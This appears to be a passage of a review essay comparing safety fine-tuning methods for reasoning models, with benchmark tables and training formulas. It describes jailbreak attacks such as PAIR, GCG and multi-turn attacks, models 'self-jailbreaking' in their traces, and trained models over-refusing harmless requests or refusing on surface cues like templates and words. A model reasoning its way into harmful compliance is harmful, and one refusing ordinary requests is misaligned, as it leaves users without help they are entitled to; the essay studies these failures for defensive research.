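| Qwen 1.5B | 74.6 / 22.7 / 9.7 | 86.7 / 20.8 / 10.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.1 / 22.3 / 17.1 | 76.3 / 11.0 / 17.9 |
| Llama 8B | 79.4 / 17.5 / 9.8 | 65.1 / 4.7 / 6.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.1 / 18.7 / 11.1 | 65.7 / 6.1 / 7.0 |

R1-ACT wins at every size on compliance, the measure the paper reports in its main text, but STAR-1 wins on safety at three of the four sizes.

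The likely reason is that STAR-1 teaches partial help and R1-ACT does not. One test prompt asks for geographical details to make an earthquake hoax believable to people in Japan. The STAR-1 model's trace contains a plan to explain the country's real seismic risks instead, which In and colleagues present as a failure. A judge scoring compliance may well agree, but one scoring safety might find nothing wrong. It is fair to conclude that a one-line verdict does about as well as STAR-1's policy reasoning, which still counts against the view that the policies are essential.

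But R1-ACT uses about as many examples as STAR-1. It shows that the examples can be much simpler, but it doesn't settle whether fewer would be enough.

### SAFEPATH: eight tokens

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, cut the training text to a single sentence, "Let's think about safety first", which is eight tokens long. They trained the model to open its trace with this sentence whenever the prompt was harmful, and did not train anything after it. If $s_1,\dots,s_8$ are the tokens of the sentence and *x* is a harmful prompt, the loss is

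$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{8} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

The 7B model was trained on 400 harmful prompts. The 8B model was trained on only 40, along with 40 solved mathematics problems to protect its reasoning, and its training took a minute and a half. Its safety data totaled 320 tokens, 8 for each harmful prompt, which is less than one average STAR-1 example. When the group varied the mixture, 8 harmful prompts were enough to produce most of the improvement on BeaverTails.

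The harmful-response rate of the 8B model fell from 36.2% to 7.7% on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, and from 37.3% to zero on a sample of 60 from StrongREJECT. The 7B model's rate fell from 41.4% to 12.7% on BeaverTails and from 49.2% to 10.4% on StrongREJECT. When a second model kept rewriting a request to get a harmful response, more than a quarter of the attempts still succeeded.

This is the best evidence for latent knowledge, because the training data contain no refusals, rules or verdicts on requests. The model wrote everything after the eighth token in its own way, so whatever it used to refuse those requests did not come from SAFEPATH.

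Training may not be necessary. Jeung and colleagues also inserted the sentence at the start of the trace in models without the fine-tuning. Averaged over the two tests, this achieved about 80% of the improvement that training gave the 7B model and 65% of what it gave the 8B model. A cruder method is to close the trace before the model has written anything, so that it answers immediately. This brought the 7B model without fine-tuning down to 8.5% on BeaverTails and zero on StrongREJECT, but made it much worse at mathematics. Yong and Bach offer a natural explanation, that a model without a trace can't use one to justify giving a harmful answer.

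The wording matters a great deal. Under the same training settings, the sentence "I think it's a harmful request" cut harmful responses further, to 2.7%, but it also cut the 8B model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 90.4% to 47.6%. In the printed example, the model calls a currency conversion harmful and refuses to do it. So a few dozen examples can teach a model to use a sentence on far more prompts than intended. The milder sentence also spreads, appearing 0.22 times per mathematics problem, compared with 1.71 times per StrongREJECT prompt. It does little damage there only because a model can think about safety first and then solve the problem.

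In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested whether opening phrases help in general. They fine-tuned three R1-distilled models on 1,000 safety examples, adding a stock opening phrase to none, a quarter, half or all of the examples. When every example had the phrase instead of none, the safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36% to 41% for the 8B model and from 23% to 26% for the 7B model, and fell from 6% to 5% for the 1.5B model. Results on WildChat changed little. Each test had only a couple of hundred prompts, so chance could account for most of these differences.

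Tomar and colleagues nonetheless call such phrases alignment signals. They point out that the phrases have a much higher training loss than other tokens (around 9 to 13, against 2 to 4) and therefore affect the weights more. But a loss of 9 means that the model gave the token a probability of about one in eight thousand, which hardly suggests that it learned to produce it. The method is also unclear, because the formula joins the phrase to the user's prompt rather than to the model's response. They print only the phrases for mathematics, which are pleasantries such as "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation". If the safety phrases were similar, the weak results are unsurprising and are little evidence about the effect of a sentence that mentions safety.

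### Ten examples

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of how few examples are enough. Most of the paper is about rewriting safety data in the model's own style, but near the end it reports fine-tuning s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each of three datasets: STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal for *Safety Tax*. It has 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each with the same one-line trace ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal.

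The first four score columns are safety rates (higher is better), and the last is the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails (lower is better).

| Training data | Examples | JBB-Behaviors | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average | BeaverTails (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 3.1 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
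| DirectRefusal | 10 | 96.0 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 89.3 | 5.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 96.8 | 88.4 | 28.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 40.0 |

(The paper prints 89.3 for ten DirectRefusal examples, although the three scores average 89.8.)

Ten STAR-1 examples raised the average from 38.3 to 98.2, and the other 990 added 0.2 points. With the other two datasets, ten examples produced 80% to 85% of the full improvement. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

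Yong and Bach had found a similar result a few months earlier. They mixed STAR-1 examples into the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train s1.1-7B, and repeated the training from the original chat model. Fifty examples, about 5% of the mixture, were enough for the new model to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on their two reasoning tests. They used the examples to prevent the damage, while Xie and colleagues repaired it afterwards, but their result also suggests that a handful of examples is enough.

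### Habit or judgement

The ten-example result rests on one 7B model and one reported sample of ten examples from each dataset. That model is also an unusually easy case because it descends from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that scores 82.8 on the same average. It therefore had more refusal behavior to recover than most of the R1 distillations.

Ten examples can still involve a lot of training. Xie and colleagues went through them five times at five times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used. Depending on the batch size, this makes between 5 and 50 updates, which could move the weights about as far as the original STAR-1 training did, or several times further. In the same paper, training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples with a gentler, LoRA-based method left all three safety rates unchanged.

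A bigger problem is that reawakening an old habit cannot explain why the model became safer than the original chat model. After training on ten STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B scores 98.4 on WildJailbreak, while the original chat model scores 56.8. The fine-tuned model may now reason its way through the jailbreaks, but it more likely refuses nearly everything that resembles its ten training prompts, because it answered only 30.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 100% before the training. Xie and colleagues call the effect "surface-level".

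The BeaverTails column supports the same reading. The harmful-response rate rises from 3.1% to 17.1% when the remaining 990 STAR-1 examples are added, so those examples do have an effect. The longer training seems to make the model more willing to answer, which has both good and bad effects, so the two models behave quite differently despite their nearly identical averages of 98.2 and 98.4.

R1-ACT, by In and colleagues, shows the same thing. Their 7B model complied with only 4.1% of harmful requests when trained without the 100 harmless examples, compared with 17.1% when trained with them. Some of the first model's safety must therefore have been blanket refusal. Training on plain refusals with no reasoning steps reduced compliance further, to 3.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a step for assessing harm produces the safety.

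Training on fifty examples changed what Yong and Bach's model did with its reasoning far more than it improved the reasoning. In about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses, the trace still contained self-jailbreaking, with the model inventing innocent explanations for the request before refusing anyway. Yong and Bach's measurements of its internal activations show that it had become less compliant overall.

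Despite this evidence, the knowledge may still be latent in the model, and the SAFEPATH results are difficult to explain if it isn't. It remains unclear whether training on ten examples connects that knowledge to refusal or makes the model refuse without using it.

### Telling activation from teaching

A safety rate cannot settle this, because every explanation predicts that it will go up. The predictions differ on prompts that the model misjudges. An experimenter could ask the untrained model to label every test prompt, harmful and harmless, as one or the other. The next step would be to train copies on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and see what each does with the prompts that the original model had labelled wrongly:

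| Prompt, and the untrained model's label | If training switches on knowledge | If training teaches | If training instils a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, labelled harmless | Still complies | Comes to refuse, more so with more examples | Refuses |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | Answers | Answers | Often refuses |
| Harmless, labelled harmful | Refuses | Comes to answer, more so with more examples | Refuses |

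In and colleagues have both the labels and the compliance rates for this experiment, but do not match them prompt by prompt. In one failure they print, a user asks how to make and store chlorine gas at home, "purely for educational purposes of course", and the R1-ACT model writes that the instruction is not harmful and complies. In another, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model writes that the instruction is potentially harmful and refuses. Both times the model misjudges the request and then acts on that judgement, which is the kind of failure activation should produce. Two examples are weak evidence, and the labels come from the model after training, but the examples suggest that the full R1-ACT set does something like what its makers claim. The ten STAR-1 examples look much more like the last column.

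Activation is also limited to bringing out what a model already knows, and some of what developers want from a safe model is a matter of choice. Another company could reasonably reject STAR-1's rule on summarising copyrighted text, for example, or its caution about unclear privacy requests. Pretraining may teach a model that stealing card details is wrong, but it cannot teach the model where a particular developer draws these lines. Somebody has to supply those rules, and probably more than ten examples of how to apply them.

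## The case that small supervised datasets are not enough

After training on ten STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B answered fewer than a third of the harmless questions in XSTest, so it seems to have learned to refuse rather than to judge whether a request is harmful. Several groups think that datasets of a thousand examples have the same problem, and they blame the training method. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the same whether the model refuses because the request is dangerous or because the prompt contains the word "exploit". Since all 1,000 of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, a model that refused everything would fit them quite well.

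Some of these critics add a second objective to the supervised training. Others switch to reinforcement learning, usually on harder prompts, so that the model learns from scores on its own responses.

### Refusals tied to the wrapper and the wording

Chat software wraps each user's message in a template, a set of markers that show the model where the message starts and where the reply should begin. The template surrounds every safety example, but it has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7B R1 distillation on STAR-1's harmful prompts and then ran safety tests with and without the template. Removing the template lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 77.7% on StrongREJECT combined with automated jailbreaks, from 84.8% to 77.6% on WildJailbreak, and from 86.8% to 76.8% on WildChat.

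The untrained model lost almost nothing on StrongREJECT, but it started at 35%, so its score had little room to fall. A model without its template also receives unfamiliar input, and may do worse for reasons unrelated to safety. Small datasets can't be the only cause of the drop, because Qwen3-4B already fell from 93.0% to 65.2% on StrongREJECT without the template before any extra safety training. That training increased its average drop across the three tests only from 13.8 to 15.8 points.

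The second shortcut is vocabulary. After training, the 7B model refused 48.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three test sets, compared with 1.7% before. To find the words responsible, Liu and colleagues masked each word or word fragment $x_i$ of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed:

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)}, c, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

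Here $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the prompt with $x_i$ masked, *c* is the reasoning trace, and *A* is the set of token positions in the final answer. The trace stays fixed, so the score does not measure a word's effect on the reasoning.

GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests around the highest-scoring words, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. Adding these examples to the training data cut wrongful refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%. With randomly chosen words, they fell to 35.3%, so about two thirds of the reduction came from having harmless examples at all. The scoring mattered more for safety. The overall safety rate fell from 90.2% without harmless examples to 85.9% with the targeted ones and 80.2% with the random ones.

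### The sentence where a trace turns

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, kept STAR-1's examples and changed what the model learns from them. They noticed that an R1-distilled model starts its trace by restating the request, and that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, usually determines whether the answer is safe. A safe answer tends to follow a sentence like "Hmm, this is concerning", while a harmful one tends to follow if the model starts planning how to help. They checked 30 responses from each of two 8B models by hand and found a key sentence in 87% of the untrained model's responses and in all of those from the model trained on STAR-1.

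Zhou and colleagues next took 148 cases in which a jailbreak had defeated the STAR-1 model, kept only the model's restatement of the request, and asked the same model whether the request was safe. It answered correctly 80.4% of the time. They conclude that the model often understands a disguised request but doesn't use that understanding when it responds. Earlier work by In and colleagues found much the same in models without safety training. The new evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 148 requests came from successful attacks, so a model inclined to call everything unsafe would do well. GPT-4o, given the same restatements, was right only 59.9% of the time.

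SafeKey adds two terms to the usual loss. For the first, two small classifiers read the model's internal activations and predict whether the request is harmful. One sees the activations averaged over the prompt and the restatement, and the other sees only the restatement. Their errors also train the model underneath, which pushes it to represent harmful and harmless requests more distinctly. For the second term, the training code hides the prompt, so that the model must produce the key sentence *k* from its restatement *u* alone:

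$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(k_t \mid u, k_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

The group adds both terms only after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with learning the responses. The classifiers are used only during training.

Zhou and colleagues trained on STAR-1's 1,000 harmful examples plus its 915 harmless ones. GPT-4o scored each output, including the trace, from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. For the 8B model, the results in percent were:

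| Test | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors, harmful | 32.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| WildChat, harmful | 53.0 | 35.4 | 27.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 72.8 | 27.6 | 18.0 |
| Response begun for the model, harmful | 70.2 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| Jailbreak over several turns, harmful | 42.7 | 48.3 | 39.9 |
| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 96.8 | 82.6 | 78.2 |

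Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful responses to plain requests but did not reduce them for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. The apparent increase in harmful responses to those jailbreaks amounts to eight conversations out of 143, which could be chance. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because STAR-1 consists of single requests, but it is the clearest sign that the training protects against only some kinds of attack.

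SafeKey did better on every safety test, but it also answered fewer harmless questions, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for refusing. Most of the improvement came from the classifiers, which alone reduced the 8B model's average harmful-response rate from 23.2% to 16.7%. The masking term alone reduced it to 22.3%. The classifiers add an explicit label to each prompt, harmful or harmless. That information was already in the data, but ordinary fine-tuning uses it only indirectly. SafeKey is therefore evidence against relying on imitation alone, but it also suggests that the thousand examples are somewhat more useful than they had seemed.

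### A thousand prompts as a warm-up

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised examples only as a preliminary step. Its method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that does not reason. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four responses with reasoning traces to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and about 3,600 responses remained after those with empty traces were removed. The model trained on these for three epochs at a low learning rate. The responses did not have to be safe, because this stage only had to teach the model to write traces and try different approaches.

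The main training used 2,000 new prompts with no written responses. Some of the harmful prompts came from attacking the warmed-up model to find its weak spots. The harmless ones were either ordinary instructions or requests that only sound dangerous. Kim and colleagues trained five versions, varying the share of harmful prompts between 10% and 90%.

For this stage they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), DeepSeek's method for R1, with eight responses to each prompt. The reward was

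$$r = f \cdot \begin{cases} s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ \sigma(g) & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases} \qquad s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is 1 if the response has a properly marked trace and 0 if not, and *m* is the highest score a moderation service gives the answer for any kind of harm. The helpfulness score *g* comes from a separate reward model, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

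The harmless prompts are essential because a model can earn the full safety reward on a harmful prompt without responding sensibly. When asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, for example, it can give a blank reply or say that cocktails are sweet. In early runs that used only harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too.

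For comparison, the group also gave the same warmed-up model further supervised training, using the same prompts with eight R1 responses to each. They then attacked both kinds of model with HarmBench requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Among responses with a completed trace, which were nearly all of them, the TARS model stayed safe 94.5% of the time and the supervised model 73.0%. The GCG attack uses the model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply. Among completed traces, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%, but the TARS model failed to complete its trace in almost a third of cases.

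Adding more harmful prompts hardly changed the supervised models. Doubling the passes in the imitation warm-up and tripling its learning rate worsened the trade-off between safety and refusals after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues think the heavier warm-up left too little variety in the model's responses for reinforcement learning to select from.

This supervised model is a poor stand-in for STAR-1, though. R1 apparently wrote the model's training responses without a policy to follow, and the responses were not filtered for safety afterwards. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 gave unsafe answers to most jailbreaks. A model that imitates R1 copies those failures, whereas the moderation service used to train TARS penalises them. Some of TARS's advantage may therefore come from better scoring of responses rather than from reinforcement learning.

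### More reasoning for harder prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, compare TARS with STAR-1 itself and offer a theory of why short safety checks fail. They model a disguised request as one harmful idea $c_0$ mixed with *k* innocent ones, such as a role-play or a coding task:

$$x = \frac{c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k}{k+1}$$

A harmful idea placed among *k* harmless ones makes up one part in *k* + 1 of the prompt. If each trace sentence that flags the harm pushes the model towards refusing in proportion to that share, the number of such sentences needed for a refusal grows in proportion to *k*. One sentence might be enough for a plain question about making a bomb, but not for the same question inside a long programming exercise. If so, R1-ACT's one-line verdict and SAFEPATH's eight tokens should fail on elaborate jailbreaks, though the comparison includes neither method.

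The theorem is better read as an illustration, because real prompts are not averages of independent ideas. Wei and colleagues also analyzed traces from Qwen3-1.7B on StrataSword, a set of harmful prompts at three levels of complexity. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time at the lowest level, 36% at the middle one and 58% at the highest. When the model refused, safety reasoning made up 55% of the trace at the lowest level and 25% at the highest. When it complied, the shares were 27% and 6%. These results fit the theory, but the causation could as easily run the other way, because a model that is already going to refuse will naturally keep writing about harm.

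RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) trains models to fit the safety check to the prompt. It starts with a supervised warm-up on 400 StrataSword prompts and 400 of STAR-1's supplementary harmless ones. The model writes its own training responses, each of which opens with a paragraph of safety analysis, longer for more complex prompts. GRPO follows, with 300 jailbreak prompts, 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1, and harmless ones. The reward is the sum of two marks:

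- The safety paragraph earns 1 if its depth suits the prompt, 0 if it is too thin or too long, and −1 if it contains no safety reasoning.
- The response earns 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

A refusal after a superficial check scores 1 in total, and a harmful answer after careful analysis scores 0. The original model, given suitable instructions, assigns both marks.

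In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded (lower is better), and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered (higher is better):

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | TARS | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.3 / 99.2 | 21.3 / 90.0 | 35.3 / 92.0 | 7.4 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.9 / 97.6 | 21.8 / 74.0 | 26.7 / 93.8 | 15.8 / 91.2 |
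| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 68.7 / 96.0 | 49.4 / 77.8 | 44.6 / 92.4 | 5.6 / 93.6 |

More jailbreaks succeed against both Qwen3 models after training with TARS than with STAR-1, so reinforcement learning does not always outperform a curated supervised dataset. RAPO outperforms both methods in every comparison, and by a very wide margin on the distilled model.

This comparison favors RAPO in two ways. RAPO's training jailbreak prompts came from the project that also produced WildJailbreak, so they resemble the test prompts (STAR-1's raw pool also drew on WildJailbreak, but its examples were filtered for other qualities). Wei and colleagues also trained the STAR-1 models without the harmless examples, while RAPO had 400, which probably explains much of the difference on XSTest. PAIR, a more independent test, succeeded on 17% of requests against RAPO's 1.7B model and 23% against STAR-1's, a small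 difference for a set of about 100 requests. On the distilled model, the figures were 15% and 55%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

RAPO's success is only weak evidence for the theory behind it. After the warm-up, WildJailbreak attacks on the 1.7B model succeeded 36.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the safety paragraph reduced this to 34.4%, rewarding only the response reduced it to 22.3%, and rewarding both reduced it to 15.8%. Deeper reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when combined with a direct reward for refusing. Even in the last round of training, the judge rated only 22% of this model's safety paragraphs as adequate.

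RAPO does not make a case for large datasets either. Its two stages use 800 harmful prompts in total, fewer than STAR-1. It adds harder prompts and a score for the model's own attempts.

### Reinforcement learning takes shortcuts too

A reward can be as easy to satisfy with surface cues as a written refusal. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B distillation with ordinary GRPO as well, and then with their own additions. The figures are percentages, except that the third column gives the average drop in safety rate, in points, when they removed the template:

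| Training | Safety rate | Drop without template | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| Supervised | 90.2 | 12.8 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 99.9 | 6.5 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| DeShortcut-Align, supervised | 86.1 | 3.6 | 33.7 | 62.8 |
| DeShortcut-Align, GRPO | 97.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 | 65.8 |

Ordinary GRPO produced a model with a nearly perfect safety rate, but that model refused three quarters of the harmless requests. At 14B, the GRPO model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the supervised model but depended more on the template.

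Liu and colleagues describe how this happens. In the first 40 steps, the reward climbs quickly, along with the model's dependence on the template. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrinks while wrongful refusals keep rising. They interpret this as the model shifting its reliance from the template to suspicious words. After that, nearly every response earns the top reward, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If all of those responses score 1, each one's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that prompt, even if its reason for refusing is crude.

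Their remedy has two parts. The harmless requests built around suspicious words make it costly to refuse on vocabulary alone. To weaken the link with the template, they process each training example a second time with the template hidden from the model's attention, and train it to give the same response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{hidden}})$$

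During reinforcement learning, the second term applies only to responses that a judge has confirmed as safe. In the supervised version, this package lowers WildJailbreak safety from 84.8% to 76.0%, so it removes some useful protection. Safety drops much less with GRPO, but the best 7B model still refuses 31% of harmless requests.

Another comparison in the same paper complicates the case for reinforcement learning. Across three automated attacks, the 7B model had an average safety rate of 86.7% after training on STAR-1 and 92.7% after ordinary GRPO. RealSafe-R1, which other researchers had trained on 15,000 supervised examples, reached 93.7%. DeShortcut-Align with GRPO had the highest rate, 97.7%.

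### Unsafe answers that resemble the original model's

If a thousand examples were too few, training on the full pool they were selected from should fix the problem. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had reasoning models of various sizes write traces for the 41,000 prompts from which Wang and colleagues selected STAR-1. They then fine-tuned six chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on those traces. This is the supervised part of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, except that the teacher and student are different models.

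Whether the student models answered safely depended partly on chance. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that many of the prompts that drew an unsafe response on a single try got safe responses more than half the time.

They then compared each trained model with its original. They ran both over the same prompt and response, and took the internal activations *h* at the final token:

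$$\text{sim} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

The similarity was higher for unsafe responses. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that these responses come from behaviour the model kept from before training. They built a filter that draws eight responses and keeps the one with the lowest similarity. Averaged over their models, the filter cut successful attacks by a relative 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. After a further stage of GRPO, the reductions were 35% and 48%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the pattern.

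The filter's results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Safety training changes refusals more than anything else, so a refusal should differ from the original model's output almost by construction, while harmful answers remain where the training had no effect. The results after GRPO are also noisy. Picking one of the eight responses at random should make no difference, yet the paper reports that it made WildJailbreak attacks 25% more successful. The filter also noticeably lowered scores on school mathematics and general knowledge, by 8% and 11%.

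In the same study, supervised training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 68% to 18% on the 7B Qwen chat model, but only from 88% to 68% on a 1B Llama model. Imitation can evidently teach a model to resist attacks that adapt to it, at least with 41,000 prompts and a large enough student.

### The reply from supervised training

Reinforcement learning is slow, because the model has to keep writing new responses as it trains. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, argue that supervised training can do as well in a fraction of the time if the model writes its own examples once, in advance, with an instruction to refuse the harmful requests. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. Their safety average combines the harmful-response rates on three tests with the rate of refusing harmless XSTest questions, so lower is better:

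| Training | Hours | Safety average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| STAR-1 | | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65 | 44.0 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |

ThinkSafe took one-seventh as long as GRPO, including data generation, and produced a safer model with slightly weaker reasoning. Its KL variant closed most of the reasoning gap by training the model to keep its original next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. On-policy self-distillation, which uses a frozen copy of the model to correct the student's own responses token by token, matched ThinkSafe on safety but took twelve times as long.

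This supports supervised training, but not small datasets. ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, a set of about 40,000 examples. Training on STAR-1's thousand examples produced worse safety and reasoning than GRPO did. The comparison is also narrow. It uses one very small model, which still gave harmful responses to 40% of HarmBench prompts after ThinkSafe training. GRPO also started without the kind of supervised warm-up that TARS and RAPO rely on, and better settings might well have improved GRPO's result.

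Lee and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for training on hard cases. SafeChain keeps a prompt only if all five responses are safe, so a prompt that the model answers safely with probability α is kept with probability $\alpha^5$. One that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own responses under this rule, training on them slightly worsened its safety average, from 19.6 to 21.3 (lower is safer). Adding the instruction to refuse let far more of the difficult prompts through, and the average after training fell to 4.5.

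## Whether selection, size or the reasoning trace does the work

Lee and colleagues got a much safer model by keeping the difficult prompts that SafeChain's filter throws away, so the choice of examples can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues similarly credit STAR-1's results to diverse prompts, traces that reason from written policies, and a strict quality filter. If they are right, a thousand carelessly chosen examples should do clearly worse than STAR-1's, but the ten-example experiment suggests that almost any thousand refusals would work.

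### Better examples or more of them

Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest distilled models on three alternatives to STAR-1. These were 1,000 random SafeChain examples, all 40,000 SafeChain examples, and 1,000 examples from STAR-1's own pool of 41,000 with an average score of 7.7 out of 10. Average safety rates in percent:

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
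| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1 pool, middling 1,000 | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1 | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Across the two models, STAR-1 beats the middling examples by an average of 11.9 points, the small SafeChain sample by 25.2 and the full SafeChain dataset by 20.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead over the middling examples to the filter, and the lead over the small SafeChain sample mainly to policy-based reasoning.

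The comparison with middling examples is the cleaner of the two, because both sets share a teacher, a set of policies and a pool of prompts. But it compares the best examples with deliberately worse ones. Measuring the filter's value would require a comparison with 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool, which the STAR-1 preprint does not report. If GPT-4o tends to give high scores, a random thousand might average well above 7.7 and train a model nearly as safe. Even the middling examples produced more than three quarters of STAR-1's improvement.

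A low score also does not necessarily mean that an example is unsafe, because GPT-4o marks down irrelevant rules as well as harmful advice. The preprint does not include a set filtered for safety alone, which would show whether the scores for relevance and logic add anything.

The SafeChain comparison is harder to interpret because the two datasets differ in prompts, teacher and policies, and SafeChain also includes harmless requests. Any of these differences could produce the gap. If policy reasoning were the cause, STAR-1's lead should be largest on disguised requests, where the model has to work out what the user wants. Instead, its lead over the full SafeChain set is largest on plain requests, at 28 and 34 points on StrongREJECT, compared with 13 and 18 on WildJailbreak and 2 and 4 on WildChat. This looks more like the effect of a stronger habit of refusing than of better reasoning.

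The paper tests the effect of size only on SafeChain, where forty times as much data raised the safety rate slightly, by 5.2 and 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues did not report training on all 41,000 of their own examples, so their "less is more" claim rests on 1,000 good examples beating 40,000 worse ones from SafeChain. The claim would be stronger if the 1,000 had also beaten the full 41,000 they were selected from.

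### Safe responses that teach bad habits

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University and Huawei, provides better evidence for strict selection. The researchers put each of 200 harmful questions from HarmBench into 20 jailbreak templates and collected several kinds of response to these prompts. They removed unsafe responses using ReasoningShield, a judge model that reads the trace as well as the answer. They then trained four reasoning models on 1,000 of the remaining examples plus 100 harmless questions from XSTest.

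The test used 50 harmful questions from the AdvBench set, each asked plainly, in a persuasive rewording, and through the rewriting attack PAIR. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across the three versions, so lower is better. The Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 32B models are R1 distillations.

| Training responses | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
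| None | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| R1, no instructions | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| R1, told to watch for risks | 14.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| R1, told to refuse firmly | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, short trace | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, checklist trace | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

Safe responses that R1 wrote without special instructions were a disappointing source of training data. They helped the three distilled models with plain questions, but PAIR still succeeded at least half the time against every model, and Qwen3-14B hardly improved at all. When Zhang and colleagues read the traces, they found five faults:

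- The trace never notices that the request is harmful.
- The trace notices, but weighs up whether to help anyway.
- The trace rejects the harmful core of the request, then considers going along with its packaging, such as a persona or a story. Zhang and colleagues call this weak vacillation.
- The trace supplies harmful details of its own, for example while explaining what a poison contains.
- The answer contradicts the trace, as when the trace decides to refuse and the answer complies.

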